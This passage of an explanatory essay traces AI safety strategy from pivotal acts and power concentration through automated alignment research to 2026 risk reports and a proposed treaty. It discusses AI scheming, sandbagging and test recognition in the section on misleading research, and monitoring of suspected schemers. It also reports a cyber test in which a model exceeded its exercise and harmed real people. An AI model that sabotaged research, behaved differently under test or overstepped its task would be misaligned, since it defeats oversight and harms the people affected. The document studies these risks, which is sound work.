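A company that could stop every government from running a large computer could probably force them to do many other things too. The main protection against this would be the character of the people in charge. MIRI's 2017 criteria for an adequate project covered character, but other countries would have no reliable way to check whether a company met them.

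Better alignment does not remove this danger and may increase it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma about any AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity. A misaligned AGI might take over, while an aligned one serves the goals of some group of people. A group with a near-monopoly on such AGI could have power that Friederich, quoted in the paper, calls "far superior to that provided by any technology today".

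Such a group could also use its AI to stage a coup at home. Coup plotters usually need soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or reveal the plan. As Bostrom noted, conspirators have to fear one another. If an obedient AI did the hacking, fighting and administration, the group would need far fewer accomplices.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how this kind of thinking has spread from companies to countries. Under what it calls the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI could easily overcome everyone else's defences. That actor could then carry out what amounts to a pivotal act, using threats or military force to stop all other AI programs and make its dominance permanent.

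They doubt that a country that won this way could stay stable internally, and they cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that AI-driven surveillance might support an "unshakable totalitarian regime". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a worldwide halt, similarly argues that continuing on the present path carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism, because even an aligned superintelligence may concentrate power.

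Governments might act against a company before it used its advantage. Christiano thought they would correctly see it as a threat to their existence, and that Yudkowsky underestimated how strongly they would respond and how hard it would be for a company to take over the world in secret. Governments might also act early against a country that sought such an advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a future in which China learns that the United States is building superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage, and threatens war.

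Christiano was not very optimistic about governments either. In 2019 he had thought it about 50–50 whether humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, and Covid lowered his confidence further. He agreed that a policy strong enough to stop dangerous AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thought its chances were still much better than the overall chance of survival Yudkowsky gave humanity. Preferring an act by one company would require extreme confidence about how governments would behave, and he did not think Yudkowsky knew enough about government to have that confidence. His argument depends only on governments being a better bet than a company aligning an overwhelmingly powerful AI on the first try.

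### Many acts by many institutions

In June 2022, Critch proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He still wanted a "pivotal outcome", a large change that puts humanity on a safer path, but he wanted it to come from a "pivotal process", in which many companies and governments each carry out part of the change.

His example was an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters would physically shut down any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several countries and companies separately designed and built the emitters and installed them in their own territory.

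Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not stop every other project, but he took this as a reason for no single actor to try. He thought a process would be safer than a single act because it would not change the whole world at once. He also thought it would be more practical, because nobody would be alarmed by one group planning to transform the world alone, and no company would have to hire developers who thought like "villains". A chief executive who hired such developers might wonder whether one would steal a copy of the AGI and use it against the company. Critch did not predict that humanity would manage the necessary coordination.

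Yudkowsky answered that the immune system was just as frightening and only sounded milder because Critch had left out the details. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had talked about burning all GPUs in order to be open about how frightening any real solution would be.

When other readers tried to fill in the details, they found some of the problems Yudkowsky had in mind. One, who had worked on secure hardware, thought that a non-nuclear emitter would still need a conventional explosive, so the network would in effect consist of missiles. It might fire one into Russia or China because it had mistakenly detected a rogue AI running there.

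Another reader worked through how the system would recognize a rogue AI. If it reacted to the slightest suspicion, it would shut down ordinary computers, but a slower reaction could let a rogue AI slip past. Without updates, a precise detector would have to be right from the start about AIs that did not yet exist. With updates, a rogue AI could attack them or the engineers who made them. The hardware specialist thought careful design could prevent many attacks but admitted that a detector might miss the rogue AI.

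These problems matter for the standard of success because the detectors still have to catch an AI that may be better at hacking than any human, no matter how many institutions share the work.

Yudkowsky was right that enforcing the outcome takes force, whoever does it, but his reply did not really address Critch's point about who does the enforcing. Governments that install emitters in their own territory by agreement are using force much as police do, and no company gets the power to dictate terms to them. The hard case is a country that refuses to join, and Critch did not explain what would happen to it.

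Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to treating pivotal acts as shameful. He thought a plan with many steps and actors would be harder to check for mistakes and might move too slowly. He also argued that an AGI project that refuses to attempt a pivotal act may be safer in the sense that it is less likely to cause a disaster itself, while leaving the world more likely to suffer one. He compared this to American regulators' decision to restrict Covid tests early in the pandemic. The restrictions made it less likely that a test would harm anyone, but the lack of tests caused much more harm.

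Bensinger also wanted people to be able to discuss pivotal acts openly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity will need one. If that happens and discussing pivotal acts has become disreputable, developers will have to improvise at the last minute. This is a good argument for studying pivotal acts, but a weaker argument for a company adopting one as its plan, which is what Critch expected to frighten competitors.

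### Less technical ability, more political ability

Critch found one comment on his April essay especially useful. The commenter suggested that every plan needs some mixture of technical and political ability. Someone with unlimited technical ability could build an aligned AI the size of Jupiter in a basement without anyone's cooperation, while a ruler with unlimited political power over the whole world would not need advanced technology. Neither extreme is realistic, and a plan with less of one kind of ability needs more of the other.

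The same comment recommended that developers use the weakest AI that can do the job, as MIRI had also advised, and prepare for sudden changes in political priorities. A vaccine developer who already had factories, trial designs and contacts at the regulator when Covid appeared could have won approval much faster, and a shocking advance in AI might give a prepared group a similar opportunity.

The plans differ in how much AI capability and how much human agreement they need. Melting GPUs, Yudkowsky's example, would need an extraordinarily capable AI and almost no agreement. An enforced international halt would need little AI capability but a great deal of agreement among governments. Critch's immune system is somewhere between them, though the problem of detecting rogue AI suggests that it needs a lot of both. The trade-off is inexact because no one has a scale for AI capability or for people's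 ability to agree, and a powerful AI might help people reach agreements.

Another reader thought a company's attitude would hardly matter once it had an aligned AGI, because the company would ask the AGI what to do. The AGI would talk its developers out of acting alone if that was a bad idea, or into it if that was the best option. Competitors could predict this, so they would have no reason to react to the company's earlier plans.

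This is less convincing as an answer to Critch. Competitors would have to trust that the AGI was aligned with everyone's interests, since one that simply obeyed its owners might help them attack. The company would also have spent the years before the AGI existed choosing staff and allies to suit its original plan.

### Whether any act has to be pivotal

Christiano also rejected the goal of a single decisive act. He thought aligned AI could reduce the danger from unaligned AI in several ways, none of which had to be decisive. It could speed up alignment research, produce convincing demonstrations of how dangerous unaligned AI would be, and use up what he called "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if aligned AI had already found the easy profits and secured the vulnerable computers, a rogue AI would have less money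 and hardware to seize.

He thought searching for one pivotal act led people to imagine unrealistic futures and give AI companies bad advice. He expected weaker AI to change the world first, so that developers would face a very different situation from the one they had planned for. He did not think humanity would survive by having the kind of plan Yudkowsky wanted, and preferred to improve its chances in many possible situations.

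Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, went further and suggested dropping the term. He was responding to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, which criticized people for using it too loosely. Kulveit thought the strict definition was also harmful, because it divides actions sharply into pivotal and not pivotal and encourages people to look for heroic deeds, which are mostly not how people make complex systems safe.

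Kulveit compared AI to a nuclear power plant. Engineers make a plant safe by adding protection at many points, so that one failure does not lead to another. Firefighters might save a plant by supplying emergency cooling, and soldiers could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but most of a plant's safety comes from the ordinary protections. Kulveit thought that the search for a pivotal act replaced a messy problem with a tidier but harder one. He challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

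Bensinger answered that the objections were very general. If AGI were an exception to the rule that heroic acts seldom work, the rule would not help anyone recognize this. The absence of past pivotal acts is also weak evidence, because nobody has built an AGI before. Kulveit replied that he had never claimed heroic acts always fail. He expected ordinary pressures to drive much of the needed progress. For instance, companies might want better alignment because it makes their products more useful, though he did not claim this would be enough.

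A third participant was willing to drop the word but wanted to keep the question it raises, which is how a plan gets humanity out of the acute risk period. Many proposals sound helpful but would not do that even in combination. The question is a fair test of both Christiano's and Kulveit's proposals, because new AI projects keep appearing, whereas a nuclear plant has a fixed number of reactors.

In the discussion under Critch's June essay, Kulveit guessed that deliberately planned pivotal acts had a 2–5% chance of being the solution. Bensinger gave pivotal processes the same odds of being how the future was saved, if it was saved at all, and proposed that each side publicly encourage people to take the other's idea seriously.

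## 2022–2026: Aligning systems good enough to do alignment research

In 2022, Christiano argued that no single act had to save the world, and suggested that aligned AI could, among other things, speed up alignment research. OpenAI made this its main safety plan. Its researchers would align an AI about as capable as a good human scientist, then use it to help align more capable ones. The plan required people to get honest research out of an AI and be able to tell that it was good, rather than build an AI that could melt the world's chips.

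### A minimal viable product

Jan Leike, who worked on OpenAI's alignment team, explained the idea in *Alignment MVP* (2022). A "minimal viable product", or MVP, is the simplest version of a product worth releasing, and Leike's was an AI aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable AI. He thought human researchers might be unable to find a complete solution to alignment on their own, but that an MVP could help them find one if one exists.

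The MVP would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many approaches at once. Alignment teams had far more good ideas than people to pursue them. With an automated researcher, they could get more research done by buying more computing power.

Leike also thought this AI would need less alignment than a general-purpose one. It could do its job without acting in the physical world or using the open internet, and it could be useful even if it left out much of what it knew. If people could recognize a good proposal, existing methods might be enough to train the AI. Developers already trained models on human ratings of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and other AI systems could help people rate the answers.

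Leike's AI only had to produce ideas and experiments, a much easier job than the one MIRI had in mind for its "minimal aligned AGI". Leike was betting that there is a useful level of ability between Yudkowsky's two extremes, the harmless literature reviewer and the AI that could solve alignment outright, and that researchers could work up from it in small steps.

Leike admitted a serious drawback. Researchers doing experimental alignment work spend most of their hours on the same tasks as other machine learning researchers, so an AI that could do alignment research could probably do other machine learning research too. By the time it contributed much to alignment, it might already be making AI more capable. He thought this would happen whether or not anyone built a minimal viable product.

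OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* adopted the goal in August 2022. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum copy of Leike's post, agreed that the idea was extremely important but saw many ways delegating alignment could fail. They considered getting good research out of early AI systems about as important as doing the research oneself.

### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team for this purpose, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on a vast scale, and align superintelligence in stages. According to the newsletter *AISN 14*, the automated researcher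 would align a somewhat more capable system, which would align an even more capable one, and so on.

Existing training methods relied on people's ability to judge an AI's work, and OpenAI expected these methods to fail once AI became much smarter than people. The team therefore planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and to study whether good behaviour on tasks that people can supervise carries over to tasks that they cannot. To check the result, it would automate the search for bad behaviour and for worrying patterns inside the network. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. The team would consider the problem solved only when its evidence convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

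The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that a human-level alignment researcher is already an AGI. If so, OpenAI would have to align an AGI before it had the help it was counting on. Leike's point about limited access is a partial answer, since an AI that only reads and writes research has fewer ways to do damage than one that runs a company. But thousands of fast copies of a human-level researcher could speed up the development of more capable AI, as Leike had recognized.

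The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it, saying its work would become part of the company's other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five people familiar with the team's work supported his account to Fortune (2024) and said the shortage had worsened after the board's confrontation with Altman in November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire him.

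The team's end is weak evidence about whether the plan could work technically, because the team had used less than a quarter of its planned time. It does show that a company can pledge a large share of its computing power to safety and then use it for other things.

### Keeping the frontier inside the safety range

Carlsmith made a much fuller case for the plan in a series of essays in 2025. He began with a deliberately simple model of one AI developer. He places every AI system on a single scale that reflects both its capability and how much power people give it. The developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful system it has built or deployed. Its "safety range" extends to the most powerful system it could build and deploy safely. The developer has to keep its frontier inside its safety range.

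It can do this in three ways, which Carlsmith calls security factors:

- *Safety progress* extends the range. Researchers might learn to control an AI's motives, reduce its opportunities to do harm, or make the rest of the world harder to attack.
- *Risk evaluation* shows where the frontier and the range are, and where the next system is likely to fall. It includes tests for dangerous abilities and forecasts.
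- *Capability restraint* holds the frontier back when the next step would be unsafe. It might come from a developer's own caution, a shortage of chips, an agreement or a law.

Carlsmith compares an AI developer to an expedition in a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, and risk evaluation is a weak flashlight. The explorers also need restraint, the willingness to stand still until they have cleared the way.

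As an example with invented numbers, suppose the frontier is at 60 points and the safety range extends to 80. If the frontier rises by 10 points a year and the range by 5, the frontier leaves the range after four years, at 100 points. If the developer slows its capability work to 5 points a year, or speeds up its safety work to 10, the gap stays at 20 points. A developer that evaluates risk poorly and overestimates its range by 10 points will expect to have six years instead of four.

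AI changes these speeds by doing some of the work. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI helps developers build still more capable AI. In the other, safe AI helps people strengthen the three security factors, which gives them safe access to more capable AI. He wants people to put enough AI labour into the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or restrain it.

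Suppose AI makes the yearly gain in capability double each year while safety research continues at human speed. The frontier then leaves the range after two years instead of four. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, the frontier leaves the range after two and a quarter years, at the same 100 points as without AI help. In this model, equal help only brings the deadline forward. People benefit from AI labour only if it helps safety more than capability, or if they use it to hold the frontier back.

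Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety, but he lists many others. AI could find and repair weaknesses in the world's software, watch for rogue AI, improve forecasts, and help countries negotiate agreements and check compliance. He contrasts this with a search for one pivotal act. Many people and systems could each make a small improvement, and he calls the combined effect a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

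A commenter on the essay thought the model described the debate about AI safety better than it described AI. The commenter also asked whose frontier and range Carlsmith meant, since survival depends on every developer's. The frontier and the range are also not independent, because much research moves both. Carlsmith replied that he had named these complications and left them out for simplicity, and that it still seemed natural to think of safety as having to keep up with capability. He had also noted that one careful developer does not make the others careful, though shared research can extend everyone's range. The model therefore covers how one company might avoid causing a disaster, but not how the acute risk period ends.

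### Between useful and dangerous

Carlsmith calls the most promising range of capability the "sweet spot", where AI is capable enough to improve the security factors radically but, given people's precautions, has no way to disempower humanity. Shah had also relied on such a range existing in his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky. If it does exist, a developer could reach it, stay there as long as possible, and use a huge amount of AI labour to work on safety.

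Limited restraint would achieve more at this stage than earlier, because people would have capable AI to help them use the time. But Carlsmith sees why people distrust a developer who races towards danger and promises to slow down at the last moment. Slowing down earlier might give governments and companies practice at cooperating, which would make later restraint easier.

There may be no sweet spot, because the ability to radically improve the world's safety might arrive together with the ability to take over, as Yudkowsky expected. The sweet spot might also be so narrow that developers rush through it in a few months, or they might reach it and fail to get useful work out of the AI. Even if they succeed, developers who continue to superintelligence will probably have to leave the sweet spot at some point. They would then enter what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", where AI is able to disempower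 people, who have to rely on its motives.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak predicted no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert research by itself and the large-scale deployment of powerful AI agents. He also expected that there would be no single brilliant insight for an automated scientist to discover, because safety would need many layers of protection and a lot of infrastructure. The need for layers fits well with Carlsmith's thousand cuts, but the lack of a gap would be a bigger problem for him, because his plan needs time in which AI is already useful and people are still in control.

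### What the first automated researcher must be able to do

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* sets the bar at an AI that safely performs all the intellectual tasks of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He takes the name "alignment MVP" from Leike, but Leike's version could be useful while doing only part of that work.

Carlsmith compares this route with one in which people work out how to align a superintelligence by themselves. An aligned superintelligence could itself do alignment research, so building an alignment MVP cannot be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could align a superintelligence alone, they could therefore also do it by building an MVP first and using its help. The reverse may not be true, since people might be able to build the MVP but not to align a superintelligence without it.

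The argument shows only that the MVP is no harder to build, and it could be nearly as hard. Carlsmith expects it to be much easier, because superintelligence brings problems of its own, such as AI that no precaution can contain. Others think people must make radical progress on alignment before AI can safely help. In a 2024 passage quoted by Carlsmith, Leahy and colleagues say the plan is in the wrong order because "we first need to achieve alignment to safely and effectively leverage AIs".

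As Carlsmith understands it, MIRI's leaders go further and want people to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment at all. One way to do that is to copy human brains into computers, which Yudkowsky once gave as an example of a pivotal act. Such copies would start with human motives. Carlsmith supports careful work on this but doubts that anyone can hold AI back long enough.

Carlsmith counts even the self-improving AI of the early plans as a form of automated alignment research. He disagrees with Yudkowsky's 2001 view of how much people have to get right before the first system starts work. Carlsmith requires only an AI that does honest, competent research and doesn't attempt a takeover, while people keep checking it.

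"Handoff" usually means the point at which AI systems, not people, do most of the work of aligning later AI systems. Carlsmith uses it more strictly, for the point at which people no longer do anything that matters to the safety or quality of the research. An alignment MVP does not require a handoff in this strict sense. People could let automated research run continuously, inspect the results as they arrive, and step in only when something looked wrong. This oversight would slow the research to some extent, and a developer in a hurry might decide that the delay was too great.

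### Whether people can judge the research

Leike's hope rests on the observation that judging an idea is often easier than coming up with it. He asked what the best of a million alignment ideas from a future model would look like. The answer depends on how often people mistake bad ideas for good ones.

Suppose 100 of the million ideas are good and reviewers accept all of them, along with one in every thousand bad ideas. They will accept about 1,000 bad ideas, so only about 9% of what they accept will be good. If they accept only one in 100,000 bad ideas, about 91% will be good. An AI that generates more ideas has more chances to produce something that merely looks right. If the developer trains the AI on the reviewers' verdicts, it learns to produce more of whatever they accept.

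Leike answered that if people cannot recognize a good proposal even with AI's help, they could not safely adopt one that a human produced either. Carlsmith thinks this is only partly right, because people usually have good reason to think a colleague was trying to get the work right. They may not have the same reason to trust an AI, which might have learned to flatter its readers or cheat on tests.

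He therefore separates two ways of checking an AI's work. People can judge the output, for example by reading the paper or rerunning the experiment, or they can judge the process that produced it, by studying how the AI behaves in many situations and what happens inside it. Evidence about the process matters more as the output becomes harder to judge. It has to show that an AI that behaves well on work people can check will also behave well on work they can't.

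Other AI systems can help judge the output by breaking a difficult question into smaller ones, as in Christiano's plan, or by arguing opposite sides in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that this always works. A large team of untrained online workers probably could not judge a new result in string theory, even with the question divided as finely as possible. Human string theorists might be equally unable to judge superhuman work. But checking work at the level of top human experts should be much easier.

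How well people can judge research also depends on the field:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Examples in alignment | Carlsmith's view of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | Did a measured score improve? | Lowering the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks | The easiest to judge |
| Normal science | Do experiments, predictions or proofs support the result? | Studying a network's internal workings; testing models trained to misbehave | Strong |
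| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing about it | Overall strategies; theories of what makes an AI an agent | Weak, with lasting disagreement |

Researchers trying to make AI more capable have many scores to improve. If a method is faulty, the product usually gets worse, and the developer can try again. Much alignment research looks like normal science, and Carlsmith is optimistic about automating it. He worries more about conceptual research, where people disagree even about which existing work is good.

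He proposes automating experimental research first and using it to improve the checking. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on how well people judge difficult arguments with AI assistance, how a model's good behaviour generalizes, and what can be learned from its internal workings. Developers could then use whatever worked when they automated conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't take major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If it does, developers would need AI help with those advances before the MVP existed.

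He also takes some comfort from commercial pressure. Companies that want AI to design drugs or business strategies have to solve similar evaluation problems and will spend a lot on doing so. That spending may come late, however, if companies automate AI research before biology. Alignment is also a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work for an AI to learn from. Somebody has to do the dull work of building alignment tools and training data.

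### When the AI holds back or misleads

Carlsmith first assumed that the AI was not scheming, meaning hiding its aims while it seeks power. A scheming AI might insert subtle errors into safety research, or deliberately do worse work than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. It would have a reason to sabotage safety research, since success would frustrate its plans, but to do honest work on capability research that made its successors more powerful. A developer could see excellent results in capability research and not realize that the AI was holding back in safety research.

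Checking has to be much stricter when the researcher may be sabotaging the work. An honest researcher's mistakes are scattered, so reviewers can estimate how many there are by sampling. A saboteur would put mistakes where reviewers were least likely to look. It might also behave well whenever it recognized a test, which would make observations of its behaviour unreliable.

Carlsmith gives three possible replies. The first AIs good enough to do alignment research may not be schemers. In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming, and expected that if highly capable AI arrived soon, developers would build it in similar ways. A research field can have a distant goal without each worker having one, so an AI might do limited tasks well with no long-term aims of its own.

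If scheming does arise, people might detect it and train it away. Some critics think this is hopeless because any AI able to do serious science will reflect on what it really wants and then turn against people. Carlsmith observes that these critics are making a strong prediction, that people won't be able to do serious science with AI that isn't scheming.

As a last resort, developers might get useful research from an AI they suspect of scheming by restricting and monitoring it. Carlsmith finds this frightening and thinks it would be better to look for another plan first. If people did try it, he thinks they should ask only for work they could check thoroughly on its own merits, and use that work to reach an AI they could trust as soon as possible.

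### Errors that pass to successors

Under this plan, each system helps align the next, so a fault in one can reach all the later ones. An automated researcher would help choose its successor's training data and design its tests. If it had a slightly wrong idea of what people want, the same mistake could affect both the data and the tests, and the successor would pass. A scheming AI researcher might cause this on purpose. Carlsmith notes that rogue AIs would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for themselves, because they would want their successors to share their goals.

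Suppose ten generations of AI each align the next, and each handoff has a 95% chance of success. If failures are independent and can't be corrected, the chance that all ten handoffs succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With a 99% chance of success at each handoff, it is about 90%.

| Reliability of each handoff | After 5 handoffs | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
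| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows how many handoffs there would be or how reliable each would be. Smaller steps are meant to make each handoff safer, but they also require more of them. If a developer replaced ten handoffs, each with a 95% chance of success, with twenty smaller ones, each would need to succeed about 97.5% of the time to keep the overall chance of success at about 60%.

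People might be able to correct some failures. If they noticed and corrected half of the failures at each of ten handoffs, a 95% success rate per handoff would in effect become 97.5%, and the chance that all ten succeed would rise from 60% to about 78%. Early systems may also be too weak for their failures to kill anyone. If only the last three of the ten handoffs were dangerous, the chance of surviving all three, at 95% each, would be about 86%.

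Whether the chance of failure rises or falls along the chain matters even more. If each generation were better at alignment than the one before, so that a 5% chance of failure halved at every step, all ten handoffs would succeed about 90% of the time. If the job became harder faster than the AI became better at it, so that a 1% chance of failure doubled at every step, the chance of success would fall to about 72% after only five handoffs. Supporters of automated alignment research expect the first pattern, and people who think superintelligence differs in kind from weaker AI tend to expect the second.

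Failures are probably not independent either. If all ten generations depended on one training method that had a 95% chance of being sound throughout, the whole chain might have about a 95% chance of success. But the generations would also share blind spots, so they would catch fewer of each other's mistakes.

### How much research AI did by 2026

Interest in the plan continued after the team that had tried to carry it out disbanded. Altman said in 2025 that he expected OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Carlsmith found something close to Leike's approach in Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman's account of the company's strategy, which has a section on "Making the AI do our homework". People often use that phrase to mock the idea, but Carlsmith asks who set the homework and points out that nobody complains about people getting AI to do their cancer research.

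In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track the automation of AI development. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from general instructions while people supervised, the level just below full autonomy.

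*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic estimated the share of its internal AI research and development led by Claude. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it with full autonomy. Because Claude was rating work done by Claude, a systematic misjudgement could affect the whole estimate. But the share led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months under the same kind of rating, which is hard to explain by a constant bias.

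The figure covers AI research and development as a whole, so it doesn't show whether alignment research is speeding up as much as the rest. In Carlsmith's model, whether the AI labour helps depends on this. Anthropic also published how it divided computing power between AI development and safety research during one week in July. It cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power, so its share doesn't measure the total effort. The same caution applies to OpenAI's old promise of 20%.

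People were already checking only a small part of what the AI did. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and about 50 of them reached a human reviewer.

It is less clear whether AI had matched the best human researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI could reproduce the research results in one benchmark about 20% of the time in 2024, and was close to the maximum score fifteen months later. But when Epoch AI, a research group, tried six leading models on real tasks from its own work in November 2026, it found that none met the standard it expects of its employees, as listed in its *Our latest work*.

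METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the danger that automated research might run out of control at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

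### How far people could trust the systems

Anthropic's estimate of the risk had gone up. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged that the company's models of summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. For the models of July 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings at "low", though the company thought the evidence might still support "very low". Anthropic argued that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all their behaviour. It acknowledged, among other limits of its case, that abilities might change suddenly with scale and that models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

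METR also reviewed this part. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

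The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. In terms of Carlsmith's model, METR thought the capability frontier was still inside the safety range mostly because it had not advanced very far. The plan depends on building a more capable model, which would weaken that reassurance.

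A test by the UK AI Security Institute had shown one way trust could fail. The institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute replayed the scenario for its own October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

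That episode could have happened without any secret plan to seize power. It is evidence against checking an AI by asking what it thinks is right and assuming that it will act accordingly. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement might disappear outside a test.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) reports encouraging cases of good behaviour carrying over from training to new situations, in experiments on older Claude models. After a model was trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas, which is quite different from advising someone. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories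 about AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits.

Jack Lindsey was more pessimistic when writing in December 2026 about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

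The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis, because Kutasov and colleagues also found a kind of training that did not carry over. They show that developers can sometimes find a better method, while Lindsey describes how often the usual results disappoint. An automated alignment researcher needs training that carries over reliably, because people can train it on experiments they can check but also want it to be honest about conceptual questions they cannot settle.

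Developers also lack a good way to tell which kind of result they have. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to game the benchmarks. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. Without such methods, a developer cannot know whether a handoff is 95% or 99% reliable.

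## 2023–2026: Halts, deterrence, leads and agreed limits

Automated alignment research might keep one company's AI safe, but it would not stop another company from building a dangerous one. MIRI's 2017 plan relied on an AI to prevent that. Since 2023, most proposals have relied on governments or AI companies instead. These include a worldwide halt, threats by countries to sabotage one another's projects, a coalition of democracies that stays ahead, and limits agreed among the leading companies.

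### A worldwide halt

Until 2023, MIRI had much more hope that some form of aligned AI would stop the spread of AGI than that governments would, because a worldwide ban seemed obviously hard to negotiate and enforce. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, explained the change of mind when MIRI announced its new strategy. The research programme it began in 2017 had "largely failed", as Soares admitted in 2020, and because of GPT-4, some of the staff had come to think that building a world-destroying AGI might take few new ideas or none. Meanwhile, politicians and the public were taking the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Bourgon still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan seemed even less likely to succeed.

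MIRI now wanted the major governments to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it out of careless or malicious hands. Yudkowsky had written in TIME magazine in March 2023 that the minimum was an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs, with governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. If governments were not ready to stop progress, MIRI wanted them to prepare an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down one project or the whole field later.

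Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented, expecting more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Nearly three years later, several companies have proposed limits on themselves and no treaty exists, which fits her forecast.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published for a general audience in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that humanity will become extinct if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding. The book was a bestseller, and a congressman held it up in Congress in January 2026, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's shorter statement of the same position, ends by claiming that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response"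 could still avert the catastrophe.

Four members of MIRI's technical governance team then drafted a treaty for such a response, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. The coalition would ban training any AI with a total of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require approval and monitoring. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation. People could keep using existing AI.

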